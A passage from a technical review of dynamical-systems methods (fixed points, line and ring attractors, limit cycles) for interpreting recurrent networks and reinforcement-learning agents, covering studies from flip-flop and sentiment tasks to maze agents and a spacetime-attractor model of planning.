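Which input to hold constant depends on the task. Sussillo and Barak used zero input for tasks in which brief pulses arrive between long silences. For a network that produced a sine wave whose frequency depended on a steady input, they ran one search for each of 51 input values. The fixed points they found did not exist without the input. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018), a software toolbox for these searches, accepts a different constant input for each starting state.

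An agent may have no natural zero input. A Sokoban agent, for example, never sees an image made entirely of zeros, so fixed points found with that input may be irrelevant to how it plays. It is more informative to hold a real observation constant during the search, and to repeat the search for other observations. This method still leaves out how the agent's actions change what it sees.

Whether a state counts as fixed depends on the tolerance on $q$. At an input of 0.54 the one-unit network has no negative fixed point, but near −0.71 its $q$ is only about $6 \times 10^{-6}$. This state passes a cutoff of $10^{-4}$, which Sussillo and Barak used for slow points in one task, but not the $10^{-8}$ used by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. A network that starts at −0.957 needs roughly 40 steps to get past it. The state therefore works as well as an attractor in a ten-step task, but it can't hold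 a memory through a task of a thousand steps.

Cutoffs from different studies are not directly comparable. Sussillo and Barak take half the sum of the squared changes, whereas Maheswaranathan and colleagues take the average over units, so the same cutoff is stricter under Sussillo and Barak's definition for any network with more than two units. The software library CANNs has a default tolerance of $10^{-12}$. Reporting how results change with the cutoff is more useful than any particular value. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried several cutoffs and obtained similar results.

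Gated networks, which learn when to keep and when to overwrite their memory, need extra care. The LSTM, a common type, passes on two vectors, a cell state and an output computed from it, and Golub and Sussillo's toolbox requires a starting value for both. If the search covered only the output, it could report a fixed point while the cell state was still changing. The Sokoban agents are built from LSTM-type layers. The agent of Bush and colleagues has 6,144 memory cells and as many outputs, so its full Jacobian has about 151 million entries. Software can estimate the Jacobian's largest eigenvalues without constructing the whole matrix.

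The search may also miss points because it only finds those near its starting states. Suppose the one-unit network receives single pulses of +4 and −4 with long pauses between them. Each pulse moves the state directly from one side to the other, so the network never visits a state within 0.44 of 0, and a search from visited states will miss the unstable point that separates the two memories. Adding noise to the starting states or using weaker pulses would reveal it. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports a much narrower search, with six starts for each rhythm, one at the network's average state and five very close to it. That is reasonable for finding a fixed point associated with a known rhythm, but it cannot rule out others.

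*Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016) presents a method that aims to find all of a network's fixed points. A directional fiber is a curve of states at which the update moves the network in one chosen direction or its opposite. Every fixed point lies on the curve, because the movement there is zero, so following the curve leads from one fixed point to the next. If the curve has separate pieces, following one may miss fixed points on the others.

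### Jacobian switching linear systems

The standard method produces a list of points but does not specify which one to use for a given hidden state. Researchers usually take the nearest. The errors of the linear approximation also build up, so Smith and colleagues could test it only by returning to the network's true state before each step. They designed the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system to avoid both problems. It consists of a second system, which they train together with the recurrent network. At each step a small auxiliary network looks at this system's state $a_{t-1}$ and picks an expansion point $e_t$, which should be a fixed or slow point of the recurrent network. The system then takes a linear step around that point:

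$$a_t - e_t = J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + B(e_t)\,(x_t - x^*)$$

Here $J$ and $B$ are the recurrent network's own Jacobians with respect to the hidden state and the input, and $x^*$ is the constant input, usually zero. Training minimises four quantities together: the task error of the recurrent network, the task error of the linear system, the distance that the recurrent network would move each expansion point in one step, and the distance between the states of the two systems. In the experiments on artificial tasks, the third quantity had a weight of 100, the fourth had a weight of 10, and the task errors had weights of 1 to 3.

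On a task that requires remembering three bits, the linear system could run through whole trials by itself and still follow the recurrent network more closely than the standard method did over single steps. But joint training changed the recurrent network's fixed points. An ordinary network learned stable points for the memories, with saddles between them. The jointly trained network had eight only marginally stable points, with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1, and no saddles between them. The same change occurred when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of a network that had already learned the task. On a second task, adding up one of two signals, joint training had little effect on the fixed points.

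The method is therefore better suited to building an easily analysed network than to examining a finished one. Anyone who applied it to a trained agent would have to check that they were still studying the same mechanism. If the approximation failed, that could also be informative, because Smith and colleagues expect it to fail only when switching between linear systems does not describe the network well.

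Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, use a different method that also avoids choosing a point. They record hidden states from many sequences and, without changing the network, fit a single matrix that predicts each state from the one before. Its eigenvalues give time constants for the whole collection. However, the fit leaves out the inputs, so the matrix mixes the network's own dynamics with regularities in the data. With an agent, it would mix the network's dynamics with the behaviour of the environment.

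### Exact searches and basin boundaries

Some networks allow an exact search for fixed points. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0, so a network of such units is linear as long as the same units stay on. Take the one-unit network $z' = 0.5z - \max(0, z) + 1$. For negative $z$, the rule is $z' = 0.5z + 1$, whose fixed point, 2, contradicts the assumption that $z$ is negative. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) calls such a point a virtual fixed point. For positive $z$, the rule is $z' = -0.5z + 1$, whose fixed point, 2/3, is real because it is positive.

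Checking every case soon becomes impractical, because 20 ReLU units have more than a million on-off combinations. The SCYFI algorithm uses the virtual points to choose which case to check next. If it starts with negative $z$ in this example, it finds the virtual point at 2, so it checks positive $z$ next and finds the real fixed point there. It can also find cycles. Brändle and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to networks that run in continuous time. They combine exact formulas for each linear region with a numerical search for the moments when the state crosses into another region.

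To find how large a disturbance the network can withstand, one needs the boundaries between basins as well as the attractors. Eisenmann and colleagues start at a saddle found by SCYFI and use the eigenvectors that lead toward it to compute the flat piece of boundary around it. They then run sample points backwards into neighbouring regions and fit the next pieces there. In a 15-unit network trained to make one of two choices, the two attractors lay 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so neither choice was much easier to overturn than the other. The method requires an update that can be run backwards, which they encourage with an extra penalty during training, and it can't find a boundary if the search has missed its saddle. The exact calculation also doesn't work for standard LSTM layers, because their gates are smooth curves.

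Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, offer a method that does not depend on ReLU units. They train a separate neural network to compute a number $\psi$ for each state, which must grow at a constant exponential rate as the system moves. For the system $\dot{x} = x - x^3$, with attractors at −1 and 1, a suitable function is

$$\psi(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{|1 - x^2|}}$$

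The function is 0 at the boundary, $x = 0$, and grows without limit toward either attractor. A function that is 0 everywhere, or throughout a single basin, would also satisfy the growth rule, so the training includes terms that discourage both solutions. The method also found the boundary between two limit cycles in a system without fixed points.

In a memory network with 64 numbers in its hidden state, Dabholkar and Barak used $\psi$ to look for the smallest change that would move the state into the other basin. The change they found was smaller than the one needed when pushing directly toward the other attractor. A test that pushes only in that direction could therefore make a memory look more robust than it is. This was their largest trained network, whereas the Sokoban agent has more than 12,000 numbers in its hidden state.

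## What fixed points have explained: memory, integration and context

Fixed-point analysis has worked best on networks trained to hold a value, add up evidence or switch between rules. These tasks are short, and researchers know what the network has to keep track of. In the best studies, researchers also tested their explanation, for example by disturbing the network or building a simpler model on the same principle.

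### Holding a value

The flip-flop task tests whether a network can store several bits independently. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) uses a version with three input channels, which are usually at 0 but occasionally carry a pulse of +1 or −1. Each of the three outputs has to keep showing the value of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two.

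A typical trained network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the three bits, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube, with saddles between them. Three copies of the one-unit network from the previous section would have the same layout, with 27 fixed points in all. Eight of these are the corners. Another 12 lie in the middle of the edges and have one unstable direction, which leads to the corners at either end. The six points in the middle of the faces have two unstable directions, and the point in the centre has three. Sussillo and Barak found 26 points in their trained network, one fewer than this total.

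The saddles help explain how a pulse changes a bit. Suppose the network stores (+1, +1, +1) and a pulse of −1 arrives on the second channel. The pulse carries the state past the saddle near (+1, 0, +1), and the network then settles at (+1, −1, +1) without further input.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues checked this picture by starting the full network a small distance from each fixed point, 100 times per point, and recording where it went. When the network started near a stable point, it always returned to that point. Across the runs from each unstable point, it went to two or more of the nearby stable points, as the analysis predicted.

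Recent work suggests that the task determines the stable points more strictly than the saddles. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) simplifies networks by making some of their ReLU units linear and then retraining them. The successfully reduced networks, their larger parents and directly trained networks all had the expected stable points. But on the three-bit task, the reduced networks had only about 41 per cent of the saddles expected from the cube, the parents 28 per cent and the directly trained networks 24 per cent. A saddle counted only if it had the right type and was close to the expected position, so some of the missing ones may lie elsewhere. Still, two networks can store the same bits and differ in how they move between the stored states.

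### Adding evidence and ignoring the rest

Some decisions require adding up one stream of evidence while ignoring another. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two monkeys to judge a cloud of moving, coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets.

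Recordings from prefrontal cortex did not support the simple explanation that the brain blocks the irrelevant signal before it reaches the area that makes the decision. In one monkey, strong but irrelevant motion shifted neural activity further than moderate, relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on the choice.

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and an input indicating which of them mattered, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end. In each context it had a row of fixed points that approximated a line attractor, with a stable point at each end, one for each answer. Relevant evidence moved the state along the line. The context input determined which of the two lines was present.

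The linear approximation explains how the network ignores the irrelevant signal. If a brief pulse displaces the state by $u$, the lasting displacement is

$$\Delta h = r\,(\ell^\top u)$$

The vector $r$ points along the line. In a discrete-time network, it is the eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue 1. The vector $\ell$ is the matching left eigenvector, scaled so that $\ell^\top r = 1$. Mante and colleagues call $\ell$ the selection vector. A pulse orthogonal to $\ell$ has no lasting effect, even if it moves the state along the line at first.

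A small example shows how this can happen. Let $a$ be the position along the line and $b$ the distance from it, and let each step apply

$$a' = a + cb, \qquad b' = 0.5b$$

The context sets $c$ to 0.5 when motion matters and to −0.5 when colour matters. A motion pulse adds 1 to both $a$ and $b$, while a colour pulse adds 1 to $a$ and subtracts 1 from $b$. Both pulses therefore move the state equally far along the line at first. In the motion context, $a$ then goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and toward 2 after a motion pulse, but from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and toward 0 after a colour pulse. The colour context reverses these results. The selection vector is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context, and its dot product with a pulse gives the final value of $a$, 2 or 0, directly.

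Mante and colleagues tested this explanation by placing the trained network at its fixed points and giving it one-millisecond pulses. The linear approximation predicted the full network's path well. The selection vector predicted a pulse's lasting effect, but the distance the pulse first moved the state along the line did not.

The line attractor depended on how the network was trained. When trained with only strong signals and no internal noise, the network developed a saddle point instead, and its state quickly moved away from that point to one of the two answers. Clear evidence does not have to be averaged over time. The network with the saddle point still selected the relevant signal in the same way.

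It is less certain that the brain uses this mechanism. The lasting effect depends on $\ell^\top u$, so context could change either the selection vector $\ell$ or the input $u$. The network could only change $\ell$, because its context input could not alter the strength of the sensory signals. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to recordings from monkeys and found that models in which context changed the recurrent dynamics performed as well as models in which it subtly changed the inputs. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* cites work showing that existing recordings can't distinguish the two mechanisms. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic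 encoding during decision-making*, found that neural activity first moves in a roughly straight line as evidence accumulates but later rotates, which simple movement along a line does not explain.

### How exact the line has to be

Trained networks usually have only approximate line attractors. A perfect one is hard to make because activity naturally decays, and feedback between the units has to cancel the decay precisely (Khona and Fiete, 2021, *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*).

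Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, examined how such approximate lines develop. Their networks received a stream of random numbers, two of them marked, and had to output the sum of the marked numbers at the end. The researchers restricted the connections between the 40 units so that a single variable described the memory and they could calculate its speed exactly. Of 100 networks, 97 learned the task, usually with a sudden jump in accuracy after a long period of little improvement.

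At the jump, the networks developed a range of values over which the memory variable hardly moved. Accuracy rose as this range grew, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. The number of fixed points was not clearly related to accuracy, and about a fifth of the successful networks had only one fixed point during and after the jump. Counting fixed points would therefore not have shown how these networks store a number.

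### Counting good and bad words

A line attractor can also explain how a network classifies text. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks to read reviews word by word and classify them as positive or negative. In the network they described in detail, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the fixed points lay along a line. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state toward one end and words such as "horrible" toward the other, while neutral words had little effect. The network thus worked mainly by counting positive and negative words.

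If this is right, the state should stop moving when no words arrive, and the network should retain the count until the end of the review. The researchers started the network from many of the states it visits while reading and ran it without input. In every case, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, so about 84 per cent of a word's effect along it would remain after 175 words, the average length of a review. The next two directions had time constants of about 100 words and would retain about 17 per cent.

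The linear approximation was good for one word at a time, with an error of about 10 per cent. Over a whole review these errors built up, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent less accurate than the LSTM. The task is therefore almost linear, but the fixed-point account describes this network best over short stretches of text.

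Counting words also can't be the full explanation, because a network that only counted would give the same answers whatever order the words came in. In a follow-up study, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of each review, and the accuracy of their best network fell by about 4 per cent.

### What "not" does

Words such as "not" push the state off the line for a few steps. To study this effect, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo invented a small language whose words had values from −2 to 2. In this language, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the signs of the next four. A trained network's state left the line for one step after "extremely" and for four steps after "not". While the state was off the line, the same word pushed it along the line by a different amount than usual or in the opposite direction.

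To find the modifying words for the network trained on Yelp reviews, they first measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the next word. The largest changes came from words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and from "zero", which makes sense because a review might say "zero stars". Two directions in the hidden state captured 96 per cent of the variation in where these words pushed the state. The effects faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words.

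They then removed the activity in the modifier directions at every step while the network read. Accuracy fell as much as it had when they shuffled the words, although the network could still count the words. Removing activity in the same number of random directions made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the network uses the modifier directions to interpret words in context.

They also used the explanation to improve a simple word-counting model, which gives each word a fixed weight. The original model classified 93.57 per cent of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.84 per cent for the best recurrent network. Letting modifying words, and the beginning and end of a review, briefly change the weights of nearby words raised the simple model's accuracy to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap.

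The first analysis of sentiment networks found the line attractor but missed this mechanism. Researchers usually plot the two directions in which the hidden state varies most, and the movements caused by modifiers do not appear in those plots. These movements are also temporary, so a list of fixed points does not include them.

### Reusing the same parts for different tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, asked how a single network switches between tasks. They trained networks on 15 tasks, using a rule input to indicate the current task. In MemoryPro, the network sees a direction, waits, and then responds in the same direction, while in MemoryAnti it must respond in the opposite direction.

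These networks stored the direction on a ring attractor, a closed loop of fixed points. Each point can store a different angle because the state stays there instead of travelling around the loop, as it would on a limit cycle. During the delay, the ring lay in a subspace of the hidden state that does not affect the output, and it rotated into one that does when the signal to respond arrived.

To check that it was the same ring, the researchers changed the input from its delay value to its response value in steps of 5 per cent, searched for fixed points at each step, and found a ring every time. Using the same method to compare tasks, they found that MemoryPro and MemoryAnti also share a ring. In a network trained on both, the rule input moved an unstable fixed point so that the same stimulus sent the state to a different place in each task. From there, the state reached the shared ring at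 the angle of the correct response.

Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable structures dynamical motifs. For example, tasks that required the network to remember only a category shared two separate attractors, because the exact angle no longer mattered. The sharing also occurred in networks almost ten times larger that had no noise, so it did not result from a lack of space.

If each motif does a separate job, damaging one should impair only the tasks that need it. Driscoll and colleagues silenced a group of units active during delayed responses, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points hardly changed during the stimulus, but during the response the ring no longer rotated properly into the directions that affect the output.

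The motifs also predict which new tasks a network can learn quickly. The researchers trained networks on two tasks that together contained the parts of MemoryAnti, one with an opposite response and the other with a delay. They then froze all the existing weights and trained only a new rule input. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly as networks that had first been trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not learned to reverse a direction were slower, and some never learned the task. Tasks that needed an unusual motif, such as deciding whether two stimuli match, were also harder to learn this way.

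A fixed point may exist without being used in the current computation. The network receives the same input before the stimulus as during the delay, so the ring is already present before there is anything to remember. At that stage the network's state rests at a separate fixed point in the centre. Finding the ring therefore does not show that the network is using it, so researchers also have to track the state. When they gradually change the input from one task to another, a smooth path between the two sets of fixed points is good evidence that the tasks share a motif. If the path breaks, a different route between the inputs might still connect the two sets.

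*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* notes that fixed-point analysis suits these networks because their inputs stay constant within each phase of a task. Driscoll and colleagues caution that the method may not capture tasks with continuously changing inputs, such as tracking a target.

### Storing an action and choosing one

The networks in these studies had to track only three bits, a running total with brief adjustments for words like "not", or an angle. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, represents a direction for each of many squares.

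The delayed-response tasks come closest to requiring a plan. During the delay, the position on the ring corresponds to the response the network will give, so it represents a future action. But as with the corridor agent, a stimulus and a fixed rule determine that action, and the network does not need to predict the action's consequences.

Stable states could store a longer plan in the same way. Encoding one of four possible moves takes two bits, so a 20-bit flip-flop could hold any of the roughly one million sequences of ten moves. Finding its fixed points would show where an agent stores its route, but not whether the agent worked out the route or is only replaying it.

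When a network adds up evidence, two answers compete and its state moves toward the one with more support. This looks more like a choice, but the evidence comes from the input, as moving dots or written words. A Sokoban board provides no stream of evidence for pushing a box left, so to compare the possible pushes by their results, an agent has to predict where each one leads. The tasks in this section do not train a network to make such predictions, because its output never affects its next input.

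## Attractors of an agent acting in its environment

Unlike a network that classifies reviews, an agent affects its own next input, and fixed-point analysis with a constant input leaves this out. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the internal dynamics of recurrent agents uniquely challenging to analyse, and suggests treating agent and environment as one coupled system. The state of this closed-loop system has two parts:

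$$x_t = (s_t, h_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment, such as the agent's position in a maze, and $h_t$ is the agent's hidden state. The next value of each depends on the current values of both.

### A stable network in an unstable loop

A network can be stable by itself and unstable in its environment. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained recurrent networks to push a mass along a line until it rests at 0. The network sees the position $p$ but not the velocity $v$, and applies a force $u$ at each step:

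$$p' = p + v, \qquad v' = v + u$$

Early in training, the networks learned to push against the current position, roughly $u = -kp$ with a small positive $k$. This rule needs no memory. If the position is held constant, the hidden state settles after one step, so a fixed-point search would find a single, very stable point. In the closed loop, however, the eigenvalues are $1 \pm i\sqrt{k}$, and their magnitude, $\sqrt{1+k}$, is above 1 for every positive $k$. With $k = 0.1$, the mass completes an oscillation about every 20 steps, and each oscillation is about 2.7 times as wide as the one before.

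A force that also opposes the velocity can stop the swings. With $u = -0.1p - 0.5v$, the eigenvalues have a magnitude of about 0.77, so the mass comes to rest. But the network has to infer the velocity from successive positions, which requires memory. In Ger and Barak's simulations, performance stopped improving for a long time, until the eigenvalues of the joint system fell below 1 in magnitude.

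An identical network was also trained to imitate one that had already learned the task, using random inputs instead of inputs from the moving mass. Partway through training, its performance on the real task became much worse and then recovered, while its imitation error improved only slightly. Its training inputs did not depend on its outputs, so small errors could not build up during training.

The idea of analysing agent and environment together predates these networks. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modelled them as two coupled dynamical systems that jointly produce the agent's behaviour. Beer and co-authors, in *May We Have Your Attention*, describe using simulated evolution to produce small networks for tasks such as telling objects apart. They could then study the whole coupled system, the agent and environment separately, and the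 individual neurons.

*A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* describes an agent that moves along a line past a narrow shape and a wide one, and senses only how close the surface in front of it is. Its network receives the rate at which this reading changes. If the agent stands still, the input is zero whichever shape it faces, so it can tell the shapes apart only by moving.

### Freezing the input of a walking robot

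In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of analysis in LSTM controllers for a simulated four-legged robot. With the sensory input set to zero, their most robust controller had three fixed points: two attractors and a saddle between them. While the robot walked, the hidden state followed a loop around these points rather than resting at any of them.

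The researchers then disturbed the hidden state during walking, and it returned to its normal activity in less than half a gait cycle. A push along the state's direction of motion changed the timing of the steps, whereas a push at right angles to it had almost no effect. A limit cycle should respond this way, because the state returns to the loop but may end up ahead of or behind where it would have been.

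The fixed points were more informative about standing than about walking, because a frozen input is a reasonable approximation only when the robot stands. A less robust controller had seven fixed points, including four saddles. With zero sensory input and a command to stand, it made the robot step on the spot, while the robust controller kept the robot balanced and almost still.

An agent without memory can still have attractors in its environment. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, studied policies that respond only to the current state. They started many runs from random positions and counted how many ended in each place. Runs of a pendulum-balancing policy converged on the upright position. A policy for landing a spacecraft had an attractor at the landing pad, but also unintended attractors whose combined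 strength was 3.9 times as great. Runs restarted from the unintended attractors did not reach the pad. An agent may therefore return reliably to a state that training never rewarded, so such returns alone do not show that the state is a goal.

### What a navigating network stores

Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, asked how a network's attractors affect the tasks it can learn. Their agent moved around a square arena, saw only the eight squares next to it, and had to find a reward in one of two places. A context signal indicated which place it was.

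The networks went through two stages of training. In the first, the agent wandered at random while one group of networks learned to report the agent's position and another learned to report the last wall it had met. In the second, the internal connections stayed frozen, and training changed only the output weights so that the agent would find the reward. A third group skipped the first stage and kept random internal connections.

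The agent never stays in one place, so there was no natural input to hold constant. Xu and Barak fed the network the average of its four possible actions and let the hidden state settle. The position networks had a smooth surface of slow points, on which nearby points represented nearby positions. The wall networks had four separate points, one for each wall, and the random networks had no slow points.

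They also had to decide how long to let the state settle. In a position network, they could read the position accurately from the state for about 25 steps. After that, accuracy fell as the states moved toward fixed points that had little to do with position. A search for only exact fixed points would have missed the surface the agent used.

The position networks did better when bars blocked part of the arena, because the reward stayed in the same place. One such network averaged 0.73 with a bar but −0.36 when the arena was stretched in both directions (−1 means failing every time). Wall networks did better in stretched arenas because they learned to act based on the last wall they had met, which still works when the walls are farther apart.

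The position networks also took new paths around the bars, but they could do this without planning. Each network computes the value of each action as a weighted sum of its hidden activations. A stored value for moving in each direction from each position, as in the lookup table described earlier, could produce the same detours. The attractors represent where the agent is or which wall it last met, not a future path.

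### Following a smell

Some trained agents have no fixed points. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, trained recurrent agents to locate the source of a smell in changing wind. At each step, the agent received the wind velocity relative to itself and the strength of the smell at its location.

While the agent followed the smell, its hidden state moved through a funnel-shaped region. After about a second or more without the smell, the agent began to spiral or swing from side to side, and its hidden state followed an almost closed loop. Singh and colleagues found both structures in four of the five agents they analysed, and concluded that methods based on fixed points do not apply to such structures.

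They could still compute Jacobians along the agents' paths. Most of the time constants were below 12 steps, or about half a second, so much of the memory was short. The hidden state also encoded the time since the agent last encountered the smell, which was always one of the two best predictors of its next action. An internal timer that switches between routines could explain much of this behaviour without the agent comparing routes.

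### Policies that settle into cycles

Li and colleagues found cycles in a wider range of agents. They used random ten-by-ten mazes and Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. Each agent had an ordinary recurrent network, a GRU (a gated network similar to an LSTM) or Mamba, a newer design that also carries a state from step to step. They trained the agents with PPO, a common actor-critic method, or with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and favour those that score well.

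In the mazes, the agent saw only the three-by-three block of squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, it returned to the start of the same maze but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned. After a few attempts it repeated the same route. Its hidden state then followed a closed loop and returned to within about $10^{-5}$ of its starting point after each attempt.

To measure whether nearby states converge, Li and colleagues compared two runs that differed only by a tiny disturbance. If $\delta_0$ is the initial distance between the runs and $\delta_K$ the distance after $K$ steps, their measure is approximately

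$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}$$

A negative value means the runs converge. At −0.01, for example, the distance between them shrinks by about 1 per cent per step. Over 1,000 steps, the values were mostly negative for trained networks and positive for random ones.

The evidence for a limit cycle is that the trained agents' hidden states both converge and follow a closed loop. Convergence alone does not establish a limit cycle, because runs also converge near a stable fixed point. Convergence also does not require training. The untrained network $h' = \tanh(0.5h + x)$ at least halves the distance between any two hidden states at each step under the same input, because its weight is small.

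Li and colleagues also added random noise to the hidden state, and in most tasks the state soon returned to the same loop. Recovery took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish. Enemies, projectiles and fish keep moving in these games, so the agent has to keep reacting and has less opportunity to repeat a fixed routine.

### Is the cycle only an echo?

The cycles might just reflect the task's repetition. For example, the network $h' = 0.5h + x$, with an input $x$ that alternates between 1 and 0, approaches a cycle between 4/3 and 2/3 from any starting state. Without input it goes to 0, so the cycle comes entirely from the input.

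Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the input repeats every $T$ steps, and each update multiplies the distance between any two states in some region by at most $c < 1$. If the states stay in that region, a full period multiplies the distance by at most $c^T$, so they all approach the same cycle. Repeated episodes can provide the periodic input that drives a stable network into such a cycle.

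To check the stability condition, they linearised one GRU agent's update at 50 successive steps of its cycle. The eigenvalues indicated decay at every step, but this is weaker than the theorem requires. Consider the matrices

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices' eigenvalues are all 0.5, but applying one matrix after the other can multiply a deviation by about 4.5. Comparing paired runs gives better evidence because it tracks the actual distance between them over many steps.

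Li and colleagues reply that sustaining a cycle requires, in addition to repeated episodes, a hidden state that produces the actions leading to the next observations in the cycle. They tested this with an "action-consistency filter". They recorded the observations and actions from one repeated route and played the observations in a loop to a network started from 100,000 random hidden states. After 1,000 steps, they kept only the states that followed a closed loop and produced the recorded action at every step.

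Most of the resulting cycles produced wrong actions. Li and colleagues call these "ghost orbits" because they last only while someone supplies the observations. The cycles that produced correct actions formed small, separate clusters and appeared only in trained networks.

The ghost orbits also show that the hidden state depends on more than the current observations. If the effect of the starting state always faded, all 100,000 runs would have ended on the same cycle. Instead, the same observations could sustain different memories, which led to different actions.

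However, an agent can pass the filter without planning. For example, one that always keeps a wall on its left and repeats the same circuit would pass, because its actions lead back to the same observations.

### What the cycles store

Li and colleagues next compared the cycles with the agents' routes. They turned each route into an image that was brightest along the path and faded with distance from it, and represented each cycle by its average hidden state. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly with each other. The correlations were above 0.7 in all ten dimensions they examined.

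Similar routes also had cycles that were close together. For a Mamba agent in mazes, the distance between two routes had a correlation of 0.95 with the distance between their cycles. In the game Jumper, the correlation was 0.85 for a Mamba agent and 0.75 for a GRU agent.

Some correlation is unavoidable because the hidden state determines the actions. As a control, the researchers generated random hidden states and adjusted them to produce the same actions as the trained agent. With these states, the correlations fell sharply after three dimensions, so the actions alone can't explain the result. But the random states contained no trace of past observations. Similar routes produce similar observations, and Wang, He and Jin found that even untrained recurrent networks can retain past observations. Feeding the same observations to an untrained network would therefore be a stricter control.

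An intervention on a GRU agent in the mazes gives better evidence that the agent uses this information. Starting with an empty memory, the agent most often took about 250 steps to settle on its best route. When Li and colleagues gave it a hidden state saved from a settled cycle, it took about 50. It still took about 50 when they kept only the dimensions most correlated with the route and replaced the rest with noise. When they randomised those dimensions and kept the rest, it took about 250 again.

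The agent therefore stores information about its route in a stable form, which lets it skip most of the exploration. This is close to a causally represented plan as Taufeeque and colleagues define it. However, the test measured how soon the agent settled, not whether it followed a particular route read from its altered memory. A more direct test would give the agent the memory of a different route through the same maze and check whether it takes that route.

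It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond repeated episodes. Li and colleagues expect that agents in continuing tasks may settle into fixed points or chaotic motion instead. They also designed their comparison of routes mainly for two-dimensional navigation. Cycles can arise without repeated episodes, as in the agents that lost track of a smell. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that networks trained by reward on decision tasks developed almost repeating cycles more often than networks trained on correct answers, which mostly settled at fixed points. A loop in the hidden state may accompany a learned route or a search for a lost smell, so its shape alone does not show what the agent is doing.

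The cycles also don't show how the maze agent first found its route. It may have predicted where different paths led and chosen the best, or it may have tried paths in the maze and remembered what worked. Either process could end in the same cycle. Li and colleagues leave open how the agent uses rewards to move from its initial hidden state to the cycle. To find any planning, researchers would have to examine the steps before the agent settles into the cycle.

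## Networks that settle on a path or a solution

The maze agents in the previous section settled into a cycle only after several trips to the goal. A network can also settle before the agent moves, so that its stable state represents a route not yet taken. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, by the neuroscientist Kristopher Jensen and seven co-authors, describes such a network, which they call a spacetime attractor. Jensen's team first built one by hand, as a theory of how the brain plans. They then trained ordinary recurrent networks to choose good moves and looked for the same structure inside them. The preprint appeared in September 2025. Two reviewers questioned some of its main claims, and a revised version followed in October 2026.

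### A unit for every place and time

When mice and monkeys have to carry out a sequence of actions, different groups of their prefrontal neurons represent different steps of the sequence at the same time. The spacetime attractor has a similar layout, with one unit for each location at each delay δ, the number of moves from now. For each square, one unit is active if the agent is there now, and another if the agent expects to be there in three moves. Planning six moves ahead in a maze of 16 squares takes 7 × 16 = 112 units, because the delays run from 0 to 6.

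The links between units follow the maze's adjacency matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the agent can move from square $j$ to square $i$ and 0 if it can't. Each unit excites the units for neighbouring squares one move earlier and one move later. Units with the same delay compete, because the agent can be in only one place at a time. The network also receives the agent's current position and the reward available at every square at every future time, so rewards can differ from one delay to the next. If someone has a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four, the restaurant is rewarding at δ = 2 and the cinema at δ = 4.

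Each unit has a potential $z$ and a firing rate $r$. In every iteration the potential changes according to

$$\tau\,\Delta z_{\delta i} = -z_{\delta i} + \beta R_{\delta i} + \log\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,r_{\delta-1,j}\Big) + \log\Big(\sum_k A_{ki}\,r_{\delta+1,k}\Big)$$

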